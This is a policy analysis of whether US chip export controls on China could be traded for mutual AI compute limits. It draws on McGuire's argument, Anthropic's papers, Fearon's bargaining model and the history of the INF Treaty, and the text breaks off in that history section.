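# Negotiating from Strength: Can Chip Controls on China Be Traded Later for Mutual Compute Limits?

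## The argument and the background it needs

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. Most defenders of the policy want it to slow China down. Some US analysts also see a diplomatic use for it. They argue that China will accept limits on advanced AI only when it faces a clearly stronger rival, so Washington should tighten the restrictions first and negotiate afterwards. This approach, known as negotiating from strength, comes from the Cold War. Its supporters' favourite example is the US missile build-up before the INF Treaty of 1987, under which Washington and Moscow scrapped their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

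### Chips, compute and compute limits

AI developers rely on specialised processors, chiefly graphics processing units from the US company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Developers need these chips to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal values until it performs well, and then to run it for users. Compute is the processing power used for both. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, attributes most past gains in AI capability to the use of more compute. It adds that compute multiplies other strengths, because a laboratory with more of it can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. The paper acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but says they lack chips and money.

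Very few firms can make the best chips. Nvidia designs them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. Chip controls are US and allied export rules that exploit this concentration by blocking the sale to China of the most capable chips and of the machines it could use to make its own. These rules are a form of technology denial, in which Washington withholds something from a rival. With missiles in the 1980s, by contrast, Washington built more of its own. China pursues indigenization, the replacement of foreign chips and chipmaking tools with Chinese ones, a policy older than the controls.

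Until late 2026 the controls governed the sale of chips but placed few limits on their use. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia. This route supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute, according to an estimate in *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode from November 2026.

Washington has both tightened and loosened the controls. It extended them in 2023 and 2024, then in December 2025 reopened sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) calls the terms of those sales transactional. In November 2026 a new rule required licences for chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, capped the compute that Chinese firms may rent, and closed a route they had used to order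 chips from foundries such as TSMC. Two weeks later Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described US policy as undecided between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement.

Chip controls are a one-sided measure that lowers China's compute without limiting America's. Under a mutual compute limit, both governments would accept a cap, either on the chips each country may make or hold or on the processing power it may use for AI. No such agreement exists.

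The terms of a mutual cap matter as much as the principle. Suppose the United States has eleven units of compute and China has one, roughly the ratio projected in a study cited by Anthropic if Washington tightens its restrictions. A ceiling of five units for each country would bind only the United States, while halving both countries' compute would leave the ratio at eleven to one. Diplomats could call either arrangement mutual, but Beijing would have good reason to prefer the ceiling.

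### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

The fullest recent statement of the argument comes from Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. He worked on US–Russia arms control at the State Department during the first Trump administration and led US–China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, advised the president not to seek an agreement on AI safety at the summit, but to create the conditions for one later. His reasoning rests on four premises:

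1. Beijing will not accept real limits on its AI while it thinks it can catch up.
2. Tighter chip controls could widen the US lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.
3. Behind by that much, Beijing would find even modest limits on US AI worth negotiating for.
4. Fear of detection and reprisal would then make Beijing keep the agreement.

McGuire bases his claim that Beijing will not accept limits now on its past conduct. He says that Washington sent technical experts to the one official US–China dialogue on AI safety, in 2024, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He also cites strategists of the People's Liberation Army who call arms control a "struggle" and think that Soviet concessions to the United States hastened Soviet decline. He acknowledges one success, a 2024 agreement between the two governments that a human, never an AI, would decide on any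 use of nuclear weapons. But that agreement did not require either side to give up anything it wanted to do, and McGuire doubts that it can be a template for limits that would slow China's development.

The 2024 meeting also suggests that Beijing may make concessions to get relief from chip controls. If Chinese diplomats spent a safety dialogue on the controls, Beijing wants that relief badly. McGuire concludes instead that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to obtain US technology.

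McGuire's estimate of an eighteen-to-twenty-four-month US lead is the most measurable part of his case but the least worked out. The lead is the time Chinese developers need to match what US models can already do. McGuire argues that Chinese firms still depend heavily on US compute, since domestic factories supply only a small fraction of what US firms use, and that four channels keep them supplied: legal purchases, rented access, smuggling, and Chinese or foreign factories that use US chipmaking technology. He says closing all four would widen the lead, but he doesn't show how he calculated the number of months. Anthropic gives a similar estimate of twelve to twenty-four months, also without a published derivation.

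The record so far is awkward for both. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, from September 2026, reports that China has continuously narrowed the gap despite the restrictions. McGuire and Anthropic accept that Chinese models are close behind, and blame leaks in the controls and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. That is a reasonable reply, and it means that past controls cannot settle what controls without leaks would do. But distillation depends more on access to US models than on US chips. Anthropic argues that a compute shortage would hamper distillation too, but if much of China's progress comes from it, chip controls alone may leave the US well short of an eighteen-month lead. When the November rule appeared, McGuire told ChinaTalk that it was good but imperfect, because closing some loopholes makes the remaining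 ones more important. Nobody will have evidence on what tight controls achieve until that rule has been in force for some time.

McGuire's argument that a wide US lead could bring China to negotiate depends on what Beijing would gain. When China is eight months behind, Beijing sees a limit on AI as a way to keep it behind. If China were eighteen months behind and losing ground, and regarded American systems as a profound threat to its security, Beijing would see a limit as a restraint on the United States. McGuire says openly that China would have little leverage in such talks. He says much less about the American side of the bargain, in which a US government far ahead of its rival would have to limit its own AI. The motive he offers is a shared interest in keeping dangerous models from, for example, a terrorist group that wants a biological weapon, and he thinks such risks will eventually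 require cooperation. His article does not address whether that motive would be strong enough to persuade a US government that had just spent years widening its lead.

McGuire writes that an agreement reached today would be impossible to verify. A wide US lead is supposed to change this, because superior American AI would help Washington detect and punish cheating. The United States would still need that lead after signing, so the deal would have to limit US AI enough for Beijing to want it while leaving the United States far enough ahead to enforce it.

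McGuire rejects two alternatives to his policy. He thinks loosening the controls and letting China catch up would be a gamble on Chinese goodwill, and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the nuclear confrontation of 1962, would be a gamble on disaster. He recalls that US–Soviet talks had produced nothing of substance before that crisis, and that nine months after it the two powers signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Yet these agreements followed a shared fright. He does not mention the INF Treaty or any other case in which one side's superiority led the other to agree to terms, so historical support for his policy has to come from elsewhere.

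McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks and limit the dialogue to AI safety, while Washington closes every loophole in the controls at the same time. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons. In his plan, the controls produce the American lead, and that lead is meant to persuade China. The controls are not a bargaining chip, meaning a programme or restriction that a government keeps partly in order to give it up. This report calls this version of the argument "lead as leverage".

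### Relief as payment

In the other version, Washington would offer to lift or ease the controls themselves if Beijing accepted limits in return. Someone who works on export control policy argued in an online debate that countries disarm as part of an arms control treaty, not before it. On this view, easing the controls early would waste them.

The writer of the same comment also gave the other version, arguing that China will agree to a mutual pause if the alternative is a race that China is losing. Under both versions, Washington should not ease the controls now. They conflict once a deal is in sight, because Washington cannot promise Beijing both outcomes. Under lead as leverage, the controls stay after the signing because the United States needs its lead to enforce the terms. Under relief as payment, the controls are removed, wholly or in stages, because Beijing signed in exchange for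 their removal.

The two versions also depend on different facts. Using the American lead as leverage works only if Beijing fears American AI. Offering to relax the controls in exchange for compute limits works only if Beijing still wants American chips, and the evidence on that is mixed. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, according to Esposito and Sergi, but their government indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. The government, which would have to sign the treaty, is holding back purchases for the sake of its own industry.

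McGuire's list of alternatives does not include this kind of exchange. He rejects loosening controls first and relying on trust afterwards. A bargain that eased controls in steps, each only after limits were verified, would avoid that objection but still face his doubts about verification.

The most developed account of chips as something to trade, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), concerns countries other than China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace interviewed dozens of officials, company staff and analysts about how widely the United States should share its AI technology, and sorted their answers into three strategies. Control keeps the technology within a small club of allies, diffusion spreads it quickly to win markets, and leverage sells access in return for concessions. Under leverage, a country that wanted US chips might have to report AI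 incidents, protect the files that contain a trained model, or check who is renting its data centres. Broader demands would include dropping the Chinese supplier Huawei or supporting US diplomacy.

Winter-Levy's paper is about states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and treats China mainly as the rival supplier, so its argument applies only loosely to China. Saudi Arabia is a customer choosing between two sellers, and the concessions on Winter-Levy's list are modest compared with a cap on a great power's computing capacity. His cautions apply better to China. Washington loses the deal if it overrates how scarce its chips are, and gives up a strategic technology for little in return if it underrates their scarcity. Supporters of the strategy also want to bargain soon, before growing Chinese chip production reduces what the United States has to offer.

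*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, fits neither camp. It argues that China will never agree to a deal on slowing AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Like McGuire, Salib and Goldstein expect pressure to work. But a threat can secure agreement only if the government making it will hold back once the other side agrees, and in that respect their proposal is closer to offering relief in exchange for a deal.

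### What Anthropic and Amodei say

Readers of this debate often place Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those who want strength first and an agreement later. Their writing partly supports this. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because it competes with Chinese developers and accuses them of distilling its models.

*2028*, published in the same month as the Beijing summit, comes closest to treating the US lead as leverage. In its optimistic scenario, US models are twelve to twenty-four months ahead, which gives the United States leverage "with which to incentivize cooperation from Beijing" on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic also says that the prospects for engagement on safety are best when the US advantage is large, but the engagement it describes is dialogue with Chinese AI experts. It does not propose a treaty or a cap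 on compute, or suggest lifting the chip controls in exchange for anything.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) instead calls for a coalition of democracies that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. Countries "less naturally aligned" could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. This slightly resembles trading relief from chip controls for concessions, since members get access to chips. But the conditions include rejecting AI-powered repression, which would require China to change how it governs itself, and Amodei does not discuss a separate bargain with Beijing.

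In September, Amodei (2026) moved closer to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps. In the last step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The essay says that global pacing will require cooperation with China, as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and asks democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", as quoted by NDTV. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarized the step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He neither claims in that summary that the controls will lead Beijing to negotiate nor offers to trade them.

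Beijing's first response was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook for AI. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, objected more mildly in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He accepted that the case for export controls may be sound, but worried that putting them at the front of a possible partnership gives up political room to gain material leverage. He would rather start from vulnerabilities that both sides recognise, as the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks did.

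For at least a week in November 2026, US policy resembled McGuire's recommended mix of pressure and dialogue. The Commerce Department issued its new rule hours before Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left for talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), the agenda included safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency channel, but not compute limits.

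### Questions the premises raise

- **Why would a weaker position make Beijing sign?** It might instead work harder to escape the position. In the online debate mentioned above, another participant objected that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, that the United States already has plenty of leverage, and that each new restriction uses up trust.
- **Did strength produce the Cold War agreements that supporters cite?** A treaty that follows a build-up may owe more to a change of leadership, or to a fright like that of 1962. And a government that builds missiles in order to scrap them is not obviously in the same business as one that withholds chips.
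- **Will the leverage last until there is a deal to spend it on?** Indigenization works against both versions, because it narrows the lead and makes relief worth less. Beijing can also push back. NDTV reports that the fear of new Chinese limits on rare earths, which US weapons makers need, already restrains Washington.
- **Would Washington pay?** One version asks it to limit its own AI from a position far ahead, and the other asks it to give up the controls.
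- **Would Beijing accept terms while it is behind?** McGuire thinks that a wide gap makes this more likely. Goldstein and Salib think that Beijing will refuse any deal that makes the gap permanent.
- **What exactly would the two sides exchange, and how would either catch the other cheating?** McGuire's answer depends on American AI good enough to detect violations, and he does not describe how it would find a hidden data centre.

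## How a stronger position is supposed to produce an agreement

The idea that strength has to come before talks entered US policy in early 1950. That February, Dean Acheson, President Harry Truman's secretary of state, said Washington was trying to widen the area of possible agreement with Moscow by "creating situations so strong that out of them can be grown agreement", in the wording of the New Zealand Press Association's *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression*. *Time* quoted him as saying that agreements with the Soviet government were useful only when they "register facts". *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR* (Love, 1950), a State Department memo on his speeches, gives Berlin as his example. The Soviets had ignored Western rights in the city until the airlift of 1948–49 supplied the western sectors and left Moscow nothing to gain by obstruction.

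By strength, Acheson meant having no weak spots. He thought that weak areas tempted Moscow to expand and that no agreement about them would last. His remedies were American arms shipments and Marshall Plan aid to Europe. In Love's summary, he never asks for a commanding lead over the Soviet Union. McGuire's argument about AI requires much more, a lead of at least eighteen months.

Acheson showed little interest in the negotiating half of his idea. He said the United States was ready to discuss disputes but would not start new talks, the New Zealand Press Association's *Cold War* reported in March 1950. At Berkeley that month he denied any wish to change the Soviet system, but he named seven areas in which Moscow had to cooperate, including free elections in Germany and Korea and an end to propping up satellite governments by force, according to Teaching American History's *Speech at Berkeley,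 California* (1950). To meet these terms, the Soviet Union would have had to surrender much of what it had gained in Europe since 1945. In September 1951, after an offhand remark by Truman suggested that Washington was giving up on diplomacy, Acheson issued a statement that the American method was to build "situations of strength" and the purpose was peace, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. By 1958, out of office, he believed that no agreement with Russia was possible, nuclear or otherwise, if the reviewer in The Spectator's *Against Kennan* (1958) read him correctly.

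### Coral Bell's criticism

Coral Bell, an Australian scholar and former diplomat, followed the phrase through the next decade in her book *Negotiation from Strength* (1962). She wrote that it had "haunted Western diplomacy since 1950" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, *Negotiation from Strength*). She thought it appealed to Americans because it combined two views of diplomacy, as compromise and as war by other means. Ian Hall explains how she distinguished the policy from containment in *Power and International Relations*, a volume of essays in her honour edited by Ball and Lee (2014). Supporters of containment expected the struggle to end only when the Soviet Union changed from within, while supporters of negotiating from strength thought the two sides could settle their differences by diplomacy.

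The main advocate of talks was Winston Churchill, who became British prime minister again in October 1951. James Richardson, another contributor to Ball and Lee's volume, writes that Bell's book contrasts Churchill's eagerness to try diplomatic openings with Acheson's scepticism and the stubborn belief of John Foster Dulles, Acheson's successor, that any negotiation was dangerous. By March 1955 Churchill considered nuclear disarmament right in principle but impossible in practice, partly because Moscow would not accept verification, according to *Addendum to Eisenhower's New Look* in the Claremont Review of Books. He disagreed with the Americans mainly about when to use the strength they had.

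Bell's thesis, as Richardson reports it, was that Western leaders were so intent on absolute military strength that they lost sight of how strong their overall position already was in the early to mid-1950s, and so missed the right moment to negotiate. Richardson says that negotiating from strength looks at first like a device for deferring unwanted talks indefinitely, and that Bell also stressed the harm done by delay. By the early 1960s Soviet diplomacy had narrowed the agenda to the status of West Berlin, and Bell judged the West's negotiating position in 1960 "much inferior" to that of 1950, as Kirkus Reviews quotes her.

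Michael Wesley's chapter in Ball and Lee adds two reasons from the book. NATO never raised the forces its plans called for, so anyone who measured strength by those plans would always find it insufficient. When the balance most favoured talks, Dulles could not hold them because American opinion was too inflamed. The second reason should worry anyone who wants to build a lead now and bargain with it later. A government persuades its public to pay for strength by describing the rival as dangerous and untrustworthy, which makes it harder to sign an agreement with that rival later.

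Unlike Western leaders in the 1950s, McGuire says how large a lead he wants. But a lead in AI is harder to measure than the number of army divisions, and the United States could easily gain an eighteen-month lead without officials in Washington agreeing that it had.

### Three mechanisms

Bell's history is about whether the West used its strength, but it doesn't settle why strength should make a rival sign an agreement. There are at least three possible reasons, and advocates tend to switch between them.

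Strength may help produce an agreement in three ways. First, it may reduce what the rival expects to get if the talks fail. In Acheson's Berlin example, Moscow gained nothing from obstruction once the airlift had succeeded. Second, it may correct a mistaken belief. A government that thinks it is about to win has no reason to accept limits, but a visible gap may change its mind. McGuire's premise that Beijing will refuse limits while it thinks it can catch up is a claim of this kind. Third, strength may supply something to trade, because a government that has built a weapon or imposed a restriction can offer to remove it.

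A stronger position could lead to an agreement in three ways, each with its own condition. Washington can make the no-deal outcome worse for Beijing just by hurting China's prospects. It can correct Beijing's beliefs only if Beijing is wrong and recognizes its mistake. It can use something it holds as a bargaining chip only if it is willing to give it up.

### Fearon's bargaining model

The standard tool for testing such claims comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement could spare both of them the losses. In his simplest illustration, two players divide $100. Either can refuse to bargain and start a fight that costs each player $20 and that each has an even chance of winning. The fight is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus the $20), so neither will accept less than $30. But both prefer any split that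 gives each of them at least $31 to fighting.

If state A would win a war with probability p, and the costs of war to the two states are c_A and c_B, both prefer a settlement to war whenever it gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This range of agreement exists because conflict is wasteful, and it widens as conflict becomes more wasteful.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI race if the alternative to an agreement is continued racing and racing harms both sides. Let s be the share of the total advantage from AI that China expects to get in an unlimited race. Let r be each side's loss from the race, in the same units, including its expense and its risk of accidents. Let x be China's share under an agreement. A race is worth s − r to China, so China accepts any x of at least s − r. A race is worth 1 − s − r to the United States and an agreement is worth 1 − x, so the United States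 accepts any x up to s + r.

Nobody has measured s or r, so the numbers below are invented, and the examples show only the direction of strength's effect. Unless stated otherwise, r is 0.1 for both sides.

| China's expected share in a race (s) | Least China accepts | Most Washington accepts | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

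Suppose tighter chip controls cut China's expected share from 0.2 to 0.1. Washington can now insist on better terms, but the range of deals both sides would accept is exactly as wide as before. A deal was already possible when China was stronger, and the controls didn't make one easier to reach. The third row is slightly worse for the argument, because the range shrinks. China's share can't fall below zero, so once Beijing would accept a share of zero, a further American gain only reduces what Washington is prepared to concede.

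So the first mechanism, a worse no-deal outcome for China, by itself supports only the claim that a bigger lead brings better terms. It doesn't explain McGuire's stronger claim that no worthwhile limit is available until the lead exists.

### Fear on one side, confidence on the other

The two sides may differ in how much they want to avoid the race, and the width of the range is the sum of China's r and America's r. A lead can therefore make a deal easier if it frightens the side that is behind. McGuire partly makes this point when he imagines Beijing seeing American systems as a profound threat to its security. If China's expected share stays at 0.2 but its r rises to 0.2, it will accept anything from 0 upwards, while Washington still accepts up to 0.3, so the range widens from 0.2 to 0.3.

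But the lead also gives the United States less to fear from a race it expects to win. Suppose that a wide lead cuts China's expected share to 0.1, doubles China's r to 0.2 and reduces America's to 0.02. China would accept any deal, but Washington would concede no more than 0.12, and the range of possible agreements would be narrower than before the controls tightened. A lead therefore helps only if it increases Beijing's fear of the race more than it reduces Washington's.

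Fearon points out that the costs in his model are relative to the value of winning. Two states that see little to gain from beating each other behave as if conflict would be very damaging, even if it would do them little damage. In an AI race this works against an agreement, because the more firmly either government believes that AI will decide which country leads the world, the smaller the expense and danger of racing look beside the prize. Officials who justify the controls by saying that everything depends on winning are also lowering their own r in the model.

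A stronger power can also be too confident to bargain. In Fearon's account, Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which they saw as a costly diversion, but they refused real concessions because they thought Japan was too weak to attack and would have to settle for less. The two countries went to war even though Russia had the kind of position that is supposed to produce an agreement.

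Fearon's model suggests a subtler version of the same problem. When one side can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows exactly what the other will tolerate, it demands that much and gets it. When it has to guess, its best demand usually carries some risk of refusal, unless failure would leave it much worse off. If Washington were comfortable continuing to race, it could rationally ask for more than Beijing would give and lose the deal without minding much.

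### When the rival is wrong about its chances

Strength can create an agreement where none existed if the two sides disagree about who is winning. In Fearon's $100 example, if each player is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80 and will accept nothing less, so no division of the $100 satisfies both.

Now suppose that Beijing expects a share of 0.4 from an unlimited race, because it trusts its engineers and its chip industry, while Washington thinks China will end up with 0.1. Beijing won't accept less than 0.3 and Washington won't concede more than 0.2, so no terms suit both until one of the estimates changes. If a run of visible American successes brought Beijing's estimate down to 0.25, it would accept 0.15, and any share from 0.15 to 0.2 would suit both governments. With r at 0.1 for each side, a deal only requires their estimates to come within 0.2 of each other.

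This is the strongest version of the case for negotiating from strength because it explains why talks could be pointless now and productive later. But it assumes that Beijing is the one making the mistake, and advocates seldom defend that assumption. If Washington raised its estimate of China's share to 0.25, a range would also open, from 0.3 to 0.35. China has kept closing the gap despite the controls, which gives Washington some reason to check its own estimate.

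A stronger position can also make agreement harder if the rival doesn't believe in it, even when the strength is real. Suppose Beijing expects to get 0.4 and Washington expects China to get 0.25, so that a deal is possible between 0.3 and 0.35. Washington then tightens the controls and, confident in them, cuts its estimate to 0.1. Beijing, confident in its ability to replace foreign chips, keeps its estimate at 0.4 and still won't accept less than 0.3. Washington will now concede no more than 0.2, so no deal is possible.

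Fearon's argument implies that Washington can't convince Beijing of its lead just by stating it. Each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so the other ignores what it says. Japan knew from good intelligence in 1904 that its army could match the Russians in the region, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about this, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. American AI companies face a similar problem, because showing Beijing their most capable unreleased systems would help Chinese developers copy them.

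Actions are clearer evidence of strength or resolve than statements, but only if a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to take them. Fearon lists building weapons among the usual ways of making a claim believable, along with mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad and staking a leader's reputation at home. The chip controls are some evidence of American resolve because US companies lose sales, though the reopening of H200 sales in December 2025 weakened that evidence. The controls are poor evidence that the United States is winning, because a government afraid of being overtaken would impose them too, perhaps more eagerly.

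Beijing's possible misjudgments are largely about its own prospects, such as how soon its factories can make advanced chips in quantity. Washington can't correct these by signalling. Only results can, and they may take years and may not favour Washington. Some of the disagreement also doesn't come from secret information. Fearon observes that analysts can reach different answers to a complicated question from the same facts, and how much advantage extra compute will bring is such a question.

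### Something to give up

The third mechanism, and with it the idea of offering relief from the controls in exchange for an agreement, looks different in the model because chips are part of the advantage that the two sides are dividing. If Washington agrees to give China a larger share than China would win in a race, it can deliver that share by holding back its own AI or by letting China have more compute. Lifting the controls is therefore a way to hand over the share, and it doesn't change the range of agreements that both sides would accept.

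An exchange widens the range of possible deals only if the thing exchanged is worth more to the side that gets it than to the side that gives it up. In the earlier deadlock, Beijing demands a share of at least 0.3 and Washington offers at most 0.2. Suppose that access to American chips would be worth 0.15 to China's ordinary economy, apart from any effect on the AI contest, and that the United States would lose only 0.03 by selling them, since its companies earn money on the sales. If the deal included chips, Beijing would accept a share of 0.15 and Washington would concede up to 0.17. Both would then accept any share between 0.15 and 0.17, even if neither changed its mind about who is winning.

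That is an advantage of trading over threatening, and it fits Fearon's view that side payments and links to other issues usually make a dispute easier to settle. But if both governments care about chips only because of the AI race, China gains exactly what the United States loses, and the exchange creates no new room for agreement. Beijing's reluctance to approve H200 purchases also suggests that it may value the chips less than its companies do.

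### A rival that insists on equality

The argument so far assumes that Beijing will accept any share that beats its no-deal outcome, but it may not. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, which implies that Beijing finds some shares unacceptable whatever the alternative. If Beijing will sign only for an equal share, a deal is possible only if Washington will concede 0.5. With r at 0.1, Washington will do that only if it expects China to win at least 0.4 without a deal. When China expects 0.45 from a race, Washington will concede up to 0.55, and an equal deal is possible. When controls cut that expectation to 0.2, Washington will concede only 0.3, so American strength prevents the agreement.

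Fearon doubts that issues are indivisible by nature and thinks the obstacle usually lies elsewhere, often in domestic politics. In the nineteenth century, for example, nationalism made it hard for rulers to trade territory as princes once had. A Chinese leader who had promised national equality might face the same difficulty, and might therefore refuse an offer of 0.3 even if a race would be worth only 0.1 to the government.

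Powell (2006) argues that supposedly indivisible issues are really commitment problems, in which one side rejects a good bargain because it doesn't trust the other to keep it. By that logic, Beijing might demand equality because it expects a smaller share to shrink further once it has given up the means to resist. Making an unequal agreement hard for Washington to revise would then help more than a longer lead.

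### What the model leaves out

The model describes a single round of bargaining. Over several rounds, a side that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later. This matters a great deal here because chip controls and China's indigenization are both changing the balance. The model also assumes that each side keeps any agreement it signs, and that each government acts as a single decision-maker, with no competing pressure from the Commerce Department, the chip industry or party factions.

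Fearon's bargaining model doesn't predict that two sides will reach a deal whenever terms acceptable to both exist. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out in a particular case is close to a coin toss. Acceptable terms, even if they exist, are probably harder to find in AI negotiations, because diplomats have no agreed unit for dividing the advantage.

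A race also puts less pressure on governments to reach a deal than the threat of war does. War starts when bargaining breaks down, so the prospect of it pushes both sides to settle. The AI race is already under way and both governments are already paying for it, so deadlock feels like carrying on as usual. The model includes nothing that would create the urgency of a threatened invasion.

The model also treats a gain and a loss of the same size as equal, but Bell thought that governments don't. She wrote that "the prospect of loss is a stronger motive in international affairs" than the hope of gain, and thought that a state would risk far more to keep what it had than to extend its power. Wesley, in Ball and Lee's book, compares the passage with later psychological research on loss aversion. If Bell was right, Beijing's resistance to the controls depends heavily on what it considers already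 its own. Chinese companies had bought advanced American chips freely for years before October 2022, so Beijing may see the controls as taking something away, and may put up with more hardship to resist them than we would expect from the figures for s and r.

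## The INF Treaty and the build-up before it

Fearon's model shows when a stronger position could produce an agreement, but we need historical evidence to tell whether one ever has. Supporters of negotiating from strength usually cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. George H. W. Bush claimed in 1992, "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked" (quoted in Wittner, *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*).

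A large American build-up came before the treaty. Historians still disagree about how much it influenced Moscow's decision to sign, and the opening of Soviet documents has added to the disagreement.

### The dual-track decision

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old medium-range missiles with the SS-20. The old missiles were inaccurate, carried one warhead each and took a long time to prepare for launch. The SS-20 carried three warheads, was fired from a mobile launcher and could hit most West European capitals from deep inside Soviet territory. Strategy seems to have played little part in the choice. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite a Communist Party official who recalled that a handful of men responsible for defence and the arms industry chose it without expert advice, while the missile factories pushed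 hard for it.

US officials were not especially worried, because their long-range missiles already covered the same targets. But the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned in late 1977 that the SS-20 was widening the Soviet advantage in Europe just as the superpowers were about to fix parity in long-range weapons by treaty. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) is the fullest short account of what followed. Steven Pifer, one of its four authors, served with the US delegation at the INF talks.

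NATO responded in December 1979 with its dual-track decision. The United States would prepare to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, each with a single warhead, while offering Moscow talks on reducing both sides' missiles to the lowest equal level. It would deploy the missiles only if the talks failed to make them unnecessary. The United States had nothing like the SS-20 in development, so its engineers had to more than double the range of an existing Pershing and adapt a naval cruise missile for launch from a truck.

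NATO needed to offer negotiations in order to build up its strength. Anti-nuclear feeling was strong in the countries that would host the missiles, and Bohlen and colleagues believe that NATO would never have approved the deployment without the offer. When the new Reagan administration seemed reluctant to start talks, the uproar in Europe forced it to go ahead with them.

### Two years of stalemate

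In November 1981, days before the talks opened in Geneva, Reagan announced the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Part of the idea came from Bonn, where Schmidt and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wanted an answer to the peace movement, according to *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*. In Washington, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger championed it. Secretary of State Alexander Haig thought it useless as a basis for bargaining. Some officials liked it for that reason, because they expected Moscow to refuse.

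Moscow refused and instead proposed that each side have no more than 600 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe by 1985, and 300 by 1990. Because Soviet negotiators counted British and French nuclear forces on the American side, the limits would have left no room for new American missiles.

In mid-1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, looked for a compromise in private conversations that became known as the "walk in the woods". Nitze suggested limiting each side to 75 launchers in Europe. The United States would give up the Pershing II and deploy only cruise missiles, which were slow and easier to shoot down. Each American launcher held four single-warhead missiles and each SS-20 carried three warheads, so the Americans would have had 300 warheads and the Soviets 225. The Soviet Union would also have limited its SS-20s in Asia to 90. Weinberger's department objected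 to giving up the Pershing II while Moscow kept its own ballistic missiles, and Moscow showed no interest in the proposal.

During 1983 the United States proposed limiting each side to 450 warheads worldwide, and later to 420. The Soviet Union offered to cut its own total by 572, the number NATO planned to deploy, if NATO deployed nothing. The Soviet delegation kept negotiating after the first cruise missiles reached Britain that autumn. It walked out when the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany in November, and Moscow also broke off the separate talks on long-range weapons.

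Reagan had expected this and didn't much mind. "We can't keep changing our proposals every time they say nyet," he wrote in his diary that October (quoted in Granieri, *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*). But that autumn was also dangerous. According to Knopf (2004), in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?*, the KGB had come to believe that the United States might be in the last stages of preparing a nuclear first strike. Western governments learned of this, apparently through leaks from KGB officers, and took steps to reassure Moscow.

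### From Geneva to Washington

The walkout turned out to be a mistake. Moscow had expected public protest to stop the missiles, but deployment continued through 1984, the protests faded, and NATO could present itself as the side that was willing to talk. By the end of the year Soviet officials were quietly signalling that they wanted to return to the talks. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to resume the INF talks, alongside talks on long-range weapons and on missile defence. Negotiators met again in March, the month Gorbachev took power.

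| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
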